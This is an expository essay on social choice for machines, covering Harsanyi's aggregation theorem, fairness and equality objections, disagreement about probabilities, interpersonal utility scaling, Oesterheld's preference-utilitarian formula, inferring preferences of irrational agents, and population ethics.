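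Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap with a proof. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total welfare and has never thought about risk. They assume that each person prefers one outcome to another exactly when it gives them more welfare, and that the utilitarian could extend the ranking to lotteries while respecting both the axioms and the Pareto condition. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must then also come from a weighted sum of utilities. Total welfare and this weighted sum therefore rank outcomes the same way. If the possible outcomes are varied enough, this can happen only when each person's utility is a linear function of their welfare. Any other social ranking that meets Harsanyi's conditions must then also come from a weighted sum of welfare.

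The argument depends mostly on the step to lotteries. Suppose that everyone would rather have a welfare of 4 for certain than toss a coin for 10 or 0. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare chooses the toss for them, because its expected welfare is 5, and so violates the Pareto condition. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would defend such a view, but it isn't absurd for someone who thinks that people are often too cautious about risks to their own welfare.

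Greaves argues that the whole dispute is about the meaning of a word. Before decision theory, she suggests, people could say which of two lives contained more well-being, but their usage didn't settle what it meant for one gain to be twice as large as another. Similarly, workers moving cubic packages can easily tell which package is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the width or twice the volume. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to settle the question by adopting the scale that comes from lotteries, and his only fault was not explaining that he was doing so. Harsanyi himself saw little in Sen's distinction, and called the refusal to use the word "welfare" for these utilities a "camouflage operation". Greaves agrees with the critics that Harsanyi's theorems lead at most to a weighted sum.

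If Greaves is right, Harsanyi made no mistake, but anyone who builds a machine must still choose how to measure welfare. Health economists can also measure it by asking how many years in a poor state are as good as one year in a good one. If Ann answers that two years on dialysis are as good as one healthy year, dialysis gets 0.5, compared with 0.7 from the doctor's gamble. The hospital's choice between dialysis for two patients and a cure for one would differ between the two scales, so patients' lives depend on which scale the designers use.

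### One dose and a coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked one of the premises. In a version of his case, there is one dose of a drug for two patients, Ann and Bob, who are alike in every relevant way. Whoever gets the dose lives, with a utility of 1, and the other dies, with a utility of 0. Giving the dose to Ann scores 1 + 0 = 1. Tossing a coin for it scores ½(1 + 0) + ½(0 + 1) = 1. A machine that maximises the sum is therefore indifferent between the two, and could break the tie by always saving the patient with the lower bed number. Many people think the machine should toss the coin, because Bob then gets a chance.

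This preference is compatible with the Pareto condition, since Ann would rather have the dose outright and Bob would rather have the toss, but it conflicts with independence. The two patients are alike, so saving Ann is as good as saving Bob, and independence implies that a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either. Anyone who prefers the toss must therefore deny that the social ranking has to satisfy independence, even if each person's own preferences do.

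Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper whose title asks whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". One can reply in the same spirit that people who decide about the lives of others should meet standards of consistency at least as strict as those for their private choices. One patient lives and one dies whether or not the hospital tosses a coin. A toss may prevent favouritism or reassure the public, but the sum of utilities already includes such effects. Preferring the toss also creates a practical difficulty. If the coin comes up for Ann, the hospital must now give her the dose, an option it ranked below tossing a coin, which raises the question of whether it should toss again.

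A defender of the coin toss can answer that Bob has had his chance. A machine could easily record this, as Thornley's agent records what it has turned down. Gustafsson's objection to such policies also applies here, but it doesn't show that anything would go wrong in the hospital.

Another response is to include fairness in the outcomes, much as Broome did with the Allais choices. "Bob dies after losing a fair toss" and "Bob dies because nobody considered him" become different outcomes. If the second is worse for Bob by 0.1, giving Ann the dose outright scores 0.9 and the toss scores 1, so the toss has the higher sum and no axiom is given up. But it is unclear whether an unfair procedure is worse for Bob if he never learns of it. If it isn't, and fairness is a separate value that affects nobody's utility, then social utility is no longer a weighted sum of individual utilities, and by Harsanyi's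 theorem the Pareto condition must fail somewhere. The finer outcomes also fit awkwardly into the proof, which mixes outcomes freely and so would need a coin toss in which one of the prizes is getting the dose without any coin toss.

### Equality: (10, 0) or (4, 4)?

Suppose one policy gives two people welfare levels of 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. The first policy has the larger sum, but two well-known rules favour the second. Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. The prioritarian rule adds up a concave function of each person's welfare, such as the square root. This function rises more slowly as welfare increases, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off.

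| Rule | Score of an outcome | (10, 0) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | w₁ + w₂ | 10 | 8 |
| Maximin | min(w₁, w₂) | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of square roots | √w₁ + √w₂ | 3.16 | 4 |

Utilitarians can reply that the example is misleading. If 10 and 4 were weekly incomes or bags of rice, total welfare would probably be higher in the equal case, because a hungry person gains more from a bag of rice than a well-fed one. But the numbers here measure welfare itself, with such effects already included, and it is hard to imagine units of welfare without picturing goods. This explains some of the appeal of (4, 4), but it won't persuade someone who understands the units and still thinks the person at 0 has the stronger claim.

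Without a formula, intuitions about equality can lead to circular preferences. In an example from Wei (2026), *Measure of Morality*, one may prefer (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and the first has the larger total. All three rules in the table avoid this cycle. Two rules that favour equality can still disagree, since maximin ranks (5, 9) last while the sum of square roots, like the plain sum, ranks it first.

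Under risk, a planner who gives priority to the worse off can overrule a preference that everyone shares. Suppose that each person's utility equals their welfare, and compare (4, 4) for certain with a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both people expect 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. A planner who maximises the expected minimum utility scores the toss at 0, and one who maximises the expected sum of the square roots of utilities scores it at 3.16. Both score (4, 4) at 4, so both pick it. These planners satisfy the expected-utility axioms but violate the Pareto condition, because everyone prefers the toss.

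The planners can respect that preference if they work out each person's expected welfare before they apply the rule. Maximin then gives the toss 5 and the sum of square roots gives it √5 + √5 = 4.47, so both planners choose it over (4, 4). But they then violate independence, because each scores the toss above both of its possible outcomes, as Diamond's critics of the outright gift do.

A defender of the square-root rule can avoid both problems by assuming that people are cautious about their own welfare, so that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Each then expects a utility of 1.58 from the toss and 2 from (4, 4), so both prefer (4, 4), and the sum of square roots is Harsanyi's sum of utilities. A prioritarian who takes this view accepts all of Harsanyi's axioms and denies only that utility is a linear function of welfare.

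Maximin has no such option. It also ranks (4, 4) and (4, 10) equally, though the second is better for one person and worse for nobody, which violates the strict part of the Pareto condition. A variant called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off person, but it is not continuous. The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for choices behind a veil of ignorance. This device is like Harsanyi's observer, except that the chooser may not use probabilities and attends to the worst position. Maximin is extreme as a general rule for risk. Rawls thought that special features of the choice justified it, but a chooser who knows that there are a million positions, of which one is slightly worse under some policy, has a good reason to consider how the policy affects the other 999,999.

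An egalitarian may also object to the Pareto condition directly, at the first step of the proof above. The "together" toss leaves both patients alive or both dead, while the "apart" toss always leaves one alive and one dead. Each patient has the same chance of survival under either toss, so the tosses are equally good by the Pareto condition. But someone who cares about how people end up relative to each other may prefer the "together" toss, because Ann and Bob are equally well off whichever way it lands.

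Harsanyi also endorsed an argument by the economist Marcus Fleming that doesn't use probability. It rests on separability, the principle that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, their ranking doesn't depend on how everyone else is doing. With at least three people and some technical conditions, separability implies that the social ranking maximises a sum with one term for each person. The sum of welfare and the sum of its square roots both satisfy separability, so the argument doesn't favour either over the other. It counts only against maximin, which violates separability. Maximin ranks (1, 9) and (4, 4) equally for two people if a third person is at 0, but ranks (4, 4) higher if the third person is at 10.

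### Dropping expected utility

Harsanyi needs completeness, continuity and independence, all of which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas do without these assumptions in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020). They begin with a ranking of the prospects an individual might face, where a prospect is a lottery over how one person's life goes. They use the same ranking for everyone, which builds in interpersonal comparison. The ranking must be transitive, but it may leave some prospects incomparable or treat some goods as infinitely better than others.

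They then place three conditions on the social ranking. It must depend only on which prospect each person faces. It must agree with the individual ranking when everyone faces the same prospect. And exchanging people's positions must make no difference to it, even if the exchange happens only when a coin lands on tails.

The case of the single dose shows how these conditions work together. By the condition about exchanges, giving the dose to Ann outright is as good as giving it to her on heads and to Bob on tails. Under the coin toss, each patient has a 50% chance of life. Since only individual prospects matter, this is as good as any other policy that gives each of them a 50% chance. One can reduce every policy in this way to the prospect of a person with an equal chance of being in each position, and then ask which prospect is better for an individual. This is Harsanyi's impartial observer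 without the assumption that the observer maximises expected utility.

The result is more general than Harsanyi's but gives less direct support for adding up utilities. The social ranking is a sum if the individual ranking follows expected utility, and maximin if the individual ranking orders prospects by their worst possible result. So the theorem doesn't settle how to distribute welfare until we know which risks are worth taking for one person. It also doesn't answer Diamond's objection, because the condition about exchanges rules out any value in the coin toss, and the condition about individual prospects rules out a preference for a shared fate.

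*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) departs less from Harsanyi, giving up only completeness. Each person has a set of utility functions, like the committee in the previous section, and so does society. Earlier work by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon found that the usual Pareto condition makes each of society's functions a weighted sum that uses one function from each person, but society could still ignore most of the combinations. Kurata and Nakamura add a condition for people who withhold judgement: if nobody thinks that one option is at least as good as another, society must not think so either. If there are two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way without hesitation, every combination of individual functions must then appear, suitably weighted, in society's set. A machine that followed both conditions therefore couldn't reach a firm answer by ignoring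 someone's doubts.

### When people disagree about the probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show what happens when they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each assigns a utility of 0 to getting no cake, 20 to getting half and 30 to getting all of it. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the split.

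A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot offer them both 27. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above ⅔, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below ⅓, and splits the cake if her weight is in between. At the two break-even weights, no way of breaking the tie gets them both 27 either.

Critch and Russell prove that a policy must let the weights change if no alternative could make one owner better off without making another worse off. The robot evaluates each owner's prospects using that owner's own beliefs, and multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner had assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, splitting scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 3. If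 the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, so Harsanyi's formula is a special case.

But whatever the colour, the bet yields a total utility of 30 and the split yields 40. Each owner expects to win at the other's expense, so they unanimously prefer the policy that is certain to yield less in total. Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity. A robot that gives Bob less weight because he was wrong about a cake also no longer counts each person equally.

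In the 1990s Mongin proved a general impossibility result for such cases. As Peitler and Schlag summarise it, when people differ in their probabilities as well as their tastes, society cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility with probabilities of its own. In the cake example, a planner who weights Alice and Bob equally scores the bet at 15 and the split at 20, however likely the planner thinks a red cake is, and so prefers the split even though both of them prefer the bet. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends the difficulty to people who hold a range of probabilities. If society must respect both agreement and shared refusals to endorse an option, it can take everyone's preferences into account only if they all share a single set of probabilities.

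One escape is to weaken the rationality conditions on society, and another is to weaken the Pareto condition. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler did the second in 2004, requiring society to follow unanimous preferences only where people also agree on the relevant probabilities. Society can then add up utilities and average beliefs, and it is free to split the cake. This is the better course for a machine that should promote everyone's welfare, because the unanimous preferences it sets aside depend on somebody being mistaken. Critch and Russell instead consider companies or countries deciding whether to share one system or build rival ones. Each will use its own beliefs to compare the shared system with the one it could build, and an offer of 27 is more likely than an offer of 20 to persuade them to join.

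## Where the numbers come from: whose welfare and on what scale

Ann values option x at 10 and option y at 0, while Ben values x at 0 and y at 6. A machine that adds up these numbers picks x, by 10 to 6. But Ben's preferences fix his utilities only up to a change of scale, so 0 and 12 represent them just as well as 0 and 6. With the doubled numbers, the machine picks y, by 12 to 10. If it rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, x and y tie. No choice Ann or Ben could make would show which answer is right.

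Larger samples of people's choices don't show whose feelings are stronger. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) describes two equally large groups choosing between a and b, where b has a utility of 0 for everyone. In the first group, a has a utility of 1 for 90% of people and −1 for the rest. In the second, it has a utility of 1 for 30% and −1 for 70%. The group averages for a are 0.8 and −0.4, so a has the higher total. If the second group's feelings are three times as strong, its average becomes −1.2 and b has the higher total, even though everyone makes the same choices as before. Asking people to rate the options from 0 to 10 doesn't solve the problem, because one person's 7 may express a stronger feeling than another's 9.

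People routinely compare one another's welfare. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare concert ticket who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He distinguishes comparisons of levels ("Ann is worse off than Ben") from comparisons of gains ("the drug would help Ann more than Ben"). Utilitarianism needs only comparisons of gains, because moving the zero point of anyone's scale adds the same amount to every option's total. Maximin has to identify who is worst off, which requires only comparisons of levels.

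If people have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, comparing their levels of welfare also lets us compare their gains. Suppose Ann on dialysis is exactly as well off as Ben without a leg, and they are equally well off in full health. Then both would gain the same amount from a cure, which fixes the ratio between the units of their utility scales.

### Which comparisons permit which rules

Sen, Kevin Roberts, and Claude d'Aspremont with Louis Gevers turned these observations into theorems between 1970 and 1980. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains the method, which is to list the changes to people's utilities that preserve all the meaningful information and require the social ranking to stay the same under those changes. For example, if comparisons between people are meaningless, doubling Ben's numbers alone must not affect the ranking, a test that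 the plain sum fails.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had already dealt with the case where each person supplies only an order of preference. He considered rules that turn any set of individual orders over three or more options into a complete and transitive social ranking. The rule must follow any preference that everyone shares, and its ranking of two options must depend only on people's preferences between those two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem (1951) shows that the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If Ann ranks three options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cal ranks them C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

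Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when people's rankings are replaced by utilities derived from their choices between lotteries, even though these utilities carry more information. Under Arrow's independence condition, each person contributes only two numbers to the ranking of two options, and a change of scale can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. The size of the gap between them therefore has no meaning without something to compare it with, such as a third option or another person's gap.

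The table gives the main results for rankings that also meet standard conditions. All of the results assume the Pareto condition, and those below the first row also assume impartiality. Some also need separability or continuity.

| Meaningful comparisons between people | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | A new unit and zero for each person separately | Dictatorship |
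| Levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Maximin and similar rules; leximin |
| Gains | A new unit for everyone together, a new zero for each person separately | The sum |
| Levels and gains | A new unit and a new zero for everyone together | The sum; leximin |

The case of Ann and Ben shows why comparable gains lead to the sum. If their numbers share a unit, we can write each option as a pair with Ann's number first, so that x is (10, 0) and y is (0, 6). A third option, (4, 6), has the same total as x. By impartiality, (10, 0) is as good as (0, 10). Moving the zero of Ben's scale up by 6 doesn't change how options rank, and it turns (0, 10) and (4, 6) into (0, 4) and (4, 0), which impartiality also makes equally good. So x is as good as (4, 6). But (4, 6) is better than y, because Ann is better off and Ben is no worse off. Therefore x is better than y, as the sum implies.

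D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, connect this result to Harsanyi's theorem. They prove that a ranking of such lists of utilities satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility theory exactly when it stays the same under a common change of unit and separate changes of zero. A planner who accepts that axiom must therefore treat different people's gains as comparable. This requirement limits what the ranking may depend on, but it doesn't determine how many of Ann's units are worth one of Ben's.

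The prioritarian sum of square roots requires still more information, because it depends on where zero is. It ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0), but if we add 10 to everyone's welfare, it ranks (20, 10), which sums to 7.63, above (14, 14), which sums to 7.48. A designer who wants this rule has to say what a welfare of zero means, for instance a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

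### Rescaling everyone to the same range

Peitler and Schlag think Arrow's independence condition is the mistake, and support this with an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, because x gives them 1,001 toys each and y gives them 1,000 each. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which y cures and x does not. Anyone who knows this would choose y. The children's preferences between x and y leave out the relevant information, which is how they would rank these against other outcomes, such as their own deaths. On a scale from 0 for a child's own death to 1 for the best outcome, an extra toy adds almost nothing, while the cure raises the fifth child from 0 to nearly 1.

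Relative utilitarianism rescales everyone's utilities so that each person's worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and adds them up. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for it in 1999. Peitler and Schlag derive it from the expected-utility axioms, the Pareto condition, impartiality and a weaker form of independence. Under this weaker condition, people's preferences about an unavailable option are irrelevant if, for each person, it is exactly as good as some lottery over the other options and so doesn't widen their range of utilities. Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends the rule to people who disagree about probabilities, by averaging their beliefs and adding their rescaled utilities.

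The answer now depends on which options set the scale. Peitler and Schlag offer one version that uses only the options on the current menu and another that uses every option possible in the setting. The menu version gives the wrong answer in the kindergarten case. When only x and y are available, each child's utilities are 0 and 1, and x wins by 4 to 1. With any two options, this version amounts to majority voting, so it produces the same circle as before with Ann, Ben and Cal.

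Using every possible option avoids the circle, but someone has to draw up the list. Suppose we add an option z, which Ann values at 0 and Ben at −6. Neither prefers it to x or y, so neither would propose it. But Ben's scale now runs from −6 to 6, which raises x to 0.5 for him. The two options previously tied, and now x beats y by 1.5 to 1. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow pointed out this sensitivity to inferior options in 1951. A company that wanted x could get it by persuading the designers to list z.

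### Range or variance?

The range of a person's utilities depends only on their best and worst options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) favours giving everyone's utilities the same variance, which takes every option into account. The paper is mainly about moral theories that a person is unsure between, but the mathematics is the same for people.

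Equalising ranges and equalising variances give the same result with two options, but they can differ with ten. Suppose Ann values five options at 1 and five at 0, while Ben values one at 1, one at 0 and the other eight at 0.5. The machine must choose between an option that Ann values at 1 and Ben at 0.5, and one that Ann values at 0 and Ben at 1. Their ranges are already equal, so if we equalise ranges, the utilities stay the same and the first option wins by 1.5 to 1. To equalise variances, we divide Ann's utilities by their standard deviation, 0.5, and Ben's by his, about 0.22. If the machine then switches from the first option to the second, Ann loses 2 units and Ben gains about 2.24, so the second option wins.

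MacAskill and his co-authors defend this result with a principle of "equal say". A person who is indifferent between all options has no influence on the sum, so we can measure a person's influence by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. If we treat the utilities as coordinates of a point and use ordinary straight-line distance, that distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal variance means equal influence. But if we measure distance by the largest single difference, the same argument supports equal ranges. MacAskill and his co-authors therefore prefer variance only tentatively.

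The paper also proves that any method of this kind that rescales separately for each decision can produce circular choices. It therefore rescales once, over all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely each was before the agent learned anything, though few people could estimate those probabilities even roughly.

Equal say is a reasonable aim for people who must share control of a machine, but it isn't evidence about their welfare. If Ben's feelings about everything are half as strong as Ann's, every method of this kind still counts the two people equally, and a utilitarian should object. Someone who believes there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger has less reason to object, because there would then be no true total for the rescaling to distort.

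### Imagining life as someone else

Harsanyi wanted the true total of people's welfare. In his account, how well off people are depends on their resources A and on personal characteristics R, such as genes, upbringing and experience. The same psychological laws combine these into a utility V(A, R) for everyone. When we imagine living as someone else, with that person's tastes, we are estimating V. Harsanyi admitted that our estimates are poor, especially across cultures, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He thought that philosophers had exaggerated the difficulty for ordinary pleasures and calamities. His example of a hard case was a group of people who say they greatly enjoy a kind of abstract art that he does not.

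This helps, but V has the same ambiguity as the original utilities. If we multiply V by a number that depends on R, say 2 for people with Ben's characteristics and 1 for everyone else, it still predicts the same choices between lotteries for each person. Evidence for one version over the other has to come from something other than these choices, perhaps from similarities in how people's bodies and brains respond to pain.

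Others hope to get the comparison from preferences, by asking people whether they would rather be Ann on dialysis or Ben without a leg. Harsanyi thought that fully informed people would agree about such "extended" preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, examine what happens if they don't. The legal scholar Matthew Adler proposed that one life is at least as good as another if everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high. But under this rule, a single dissenter with a rational taste for hardship can block the verdict that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. Rules that settle more cases are subject to a variant of Arrow's impossibility theorem.

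Greaves and Lederman advise supporters of extended preferences to give up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, though they consider other objections to the approach fatal. Relative utilitarianism also gives up this condition. So people who disagree about what it is like to be Ann still need a rule for combining their answers, which the extended-preferences approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

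### Adding up choices instead of utilities

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey avoid needing a common unit of utility by averaging people's choices. In their example, 90% of one group and 30% of the other would pick option a over option b. With equal weights, their planner picks a with 60% probability and b with 40%. Tripling the second group's utilities doesn't change these probabilities because everyone still makes the same choice.

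They derive this rule from a Pareto condition on probabilities, which requires the planner's choice probabilities to satisfy every linear condition that all the groups' choice probabilities satisfy. For example, if every group would choose *a* at least twice as often as *b*, the planner must do so too. They also report that, as long as every group has a positive weight, the rule achieves at least some fixed fraction of the highest possible total utility, however strong each group's feelings really are. A planner who assumes a scale and maximises the sum can do arbitrarily badly if the scale is wrong.

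The drawback is that strong feelings count no more than weak ones. With equal weights for the five kindergarten children, the planner chooses the extra toys four times out of five, and the sick child dies. For Ann and Ben, it tosses a coin. This is a bad rule for a rescue robot, which usually has good evidence that a death matters more than a delay. It may be a fair way to settle a dispute between people whose stakes are unknown but probably similar.

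### Whose preferences count: Oesterheld's formula

All of these methods start from a list of people. A robot that perceives only matter in motion has no such list, and its designers must decide whether the list should include animals, infants or other machines. Preference utilitarianism defines welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) tries to derive both the list and the preferences from a physical description of the world.

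This formalisation models the world as a generalised cellular automaton, which consists of a collection of cells, a finite set of states that each cell can be in, and a rule that determines the next state of all the cells from their present state. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, the cells form a grid, and each is alive or dead depending on the previous state of its neighbours. A history h is the full sequence of states from the beginning. The description contains no agents. Oesterheld defines a structure s as any pattern of states on any finite set of cells, and s@i as the event that this pattern exists at time step i. A person at a given moment would be one such structure, as would a stone, or half of the person together with half of the stone.

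The next step assigns goals to structures. Imagine that someone who wanted to maximise a utility function u had picked the pattern for this place and time. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each u, given the pattern:

P(u | s@i) = P(s@i | u) × P(u) / P(s@i)

P(s@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with goal u would have picked this pattern. It is high if the pattern promotes u well and few other patterns do. P(u) is the prior, the plausibility of the goal before we look at the pattern. Dividing by P(s@i) makes the probabilities of all the possible goals add up to 1.

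Suppose that a region of the grid could hold 1,000 different patterns, and that ten of them, including the one we find there, act like a thermostat, keeping the number of live cells nearby steady. We consider only two hypotheses. Under the first, the goal is steadiness and the chooser picks one of the ten at random, so our pattern has a probability of 1/10. Under the second, u is constant, meaning that nothing matters, and our pattern has a probability of 1/1,000. If the prior for steadiness is 0.001, its posterior probability is about 9%. If 500 of the patterns would have kept things steady, the posterior falls to 0.2%, because steadiness would then be little evidence of a goal. Oesterheld makes the same point about entropy, which increases almost everywhere and so shouldn't count as anyone's aim.

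The posterior depends heavily on the prior. In the example with ten patterns, raising the prior from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the posterior from 9% to 50%. Oesterheld suggests using the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's prior, which gives a lower probability to functions that take longer to describe in a programming language. Oesterheld concedes that the choice of prior is ultimately subjective.

A structure's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities, and the value of a history is the total over all time steps and all structures:

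U(s@i) = Σᵤ P(u | s@i) × u(h)

W(h) = Σᵢ Σₛ U(s@i) = Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s@i) × u(h)

The right act is the one that leads to the history with the highest W.

### Thermostats, stones and fragments of people

The formula has no threshold for consciousness, or even for life. A stone has almost no influence if nearly all of its probability falls on constant functions, which give every history the same score and so never affect a choice. The thermostat-like pattern does have influence. Its goal has a probability of 9%, so eleven such patterns have about as much weight as one being whose goal is certain, if their utilities have the same range. Someone who thinks that moral standing comes in degrees may welcome this. But simple goals also get the highest priors and simple systems are very numerous, and Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

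Another problem is that the sum over all finite sets of cells includes a person, the same person without one cell, the same person without two cells, and so on. Many of these fragments would support almost the same conclusion about goals as the whole person. Large beings might therefore count many times over because they have more parts to leave out.

The formula improves on informal preference utilitarianism in one respect, because its users must state assumptions that the informal version leaves vague. It is still incomplete, because the probability P(s@i | u) requires an account of rational choice, on which decision theorists disagree. The formula also needs a common scale. Oesterheld openly sets this problem aside, though he mentions in passing that utilities could be limited to the interval from 0 to 1, which leads back to the rescaling methods. The infinite sums may also have no finite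 value.

Even with all these gaps filled, no machine could calculate the answer exactly, because no algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior. Applying the formula to our world would also require translating it into actual physics and describing every particle. Oesterheld offers the formula as a first step towards a specification, and observes that even its moral flaws are hard to find because it can't be computed.

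### When people make mistakes

Oesterheld's chooser is approximately rational, but people often aren't. A woman who buys cigarettes every morning may want to smoke, or she may want to quit but lack self-control. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how hard it is to tell such explanations apart. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R).

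For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is short, because one such planner produces π whatever the reward is. Watching the smoker for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even for an observer who can predict perfectly what she would do in every situation. Whatever a machine then does on her behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

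Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do, at each moment, exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever she wants most at that moment.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner always picks what she wants least.

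Each of these takes hardly more information to describe than the behaviour itself. A sensible account, which gives her lasting aims and specific weaknesses, takes more. Any sensible account also has a mirror image of nearly the same length, in which all her wants are reversed and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. These arguments are partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language, but a language would favour the sensible account only if that bias were built into it.

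Armstrong and Mindermann also mention the ambiguity of scale, and call it unproblematic because rescaling one person's rewards doesn't change which act is best for that person. This is true when a machine serves one person, but when it serves both Ann and Ben, the choice between x and y depends on how their rewards are scaled.

Designers can get around this problem by assuming something about the planner. A common assumption in machine learning is that people choose better options more often and make random errors. This works for occasional slips, but a smoker who gives in every morning isn't making random errors, and the machine will infer that she likes smoking. Other researchers have assumed particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future, and inferred preferences and biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation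 of behaviour can establish them. People do often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so designers could start from those shared judgements and give the smoker's considered wish to quit more weight than her cigarette purchases. Giving the purchases more weight would make the machine count her cigarettes as a benefit.

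## Where the sum gives no answer or an extreme one

Suppose every person's welfare can be measured on a common scale, where zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding up these numbers can still give no answer, or an extreme one, if a choice affects how many people exist, if its effects never end, or if it offers a tiny chance of something enormous.

### When the number of people changes

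Harsanyi's theorems concern a fixed group of people. When a policy changes the number of people, total and average welfare can favour different outcomes. An example is a choice between ten billion people at a welfare of 100 and ten trillion people at 0.2, whose lives are only just worth living. The critical-level sum in the table subtracts a fixed amount, here 1, from each person's welfare before adding.

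| Rule | Ten billion at 100 | Ten trillion at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| Average | 100 | 0.2 |
| Critical-level sum | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | −8 × 10¹² |

The total view ranks the larger population higher, a kind of result the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius gives the general form in *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009): for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, there is a better one with very low positive welfare.

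Averaging avoids this result but has other problems. If ten billion people at 100 already exist, adding ten billion more at 90 lowers the average to 95. Adding a million people in agony, at −100, lowers it only to 99.98, so by the average, adding the people in agony is better. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* recalls another objection, that a couple might have to study ancient Egypt to work out whether having a child would make the world better, because the child could raise or lower the average of all lives that ever exist, depending on how well people lived then.

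Under the critical-level sum, a life at 0.5 scores −0.5, although it is worth living. Creating a thousand such people scores −500, which is worse than creating one person in agony, at −101. The Repugnant Conclusion also still holds for lives slightly above the critical level, since ten trillion people at 1.2 score 2 × 10¹², more than ten billion at 100. A higher critical level makes this second result easier to accept, because those lives are better, but the rule then counts more of the lives worth living as losses.

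### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Arrhenius proved that no formula can avoid all such results. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents a short version of his argument with four conditions:

- Quality: at least one equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make things worse.
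- Inequality aversion: if enough badly off people join a well-off group, it would be at least as good for everyone to be equal at any level above that of the badly off, even one only slightly above it.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two equal populations have the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.

Suppose that the population in the first condition is our ten billion people at 100. By dominance addition, raising them to 101 and adding a vast number of people at 0.1 is no worse. If enough people are added, having everyone at 0.15 would be at least as good, by inequality aversion. Having everyone at 0.2 would be better still, by egalitarian dominance. So a huge population at 0.2 is better than ten billion people at 100, which contradicts the quality condition.

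Each of the three rules breaks a condition. The total view violates quality, while the average view and the critical-level sum violate dominance addition.

The usual response is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does. Nobody can picture ten trillion lives, so our reaction to them may be unreliable. Teruji Thomas also sets out a short argument for the conclusion in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Suppose that whenever everyone loses a little welfare, adding enough people at the new level can make up for the loss. Then some population at 99 is at least as good as the ten billion at 100, some population at 98 is at least as good as that one, and so on down. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must say at what level a slight loss becomes too great for any number of extra lives to make up.

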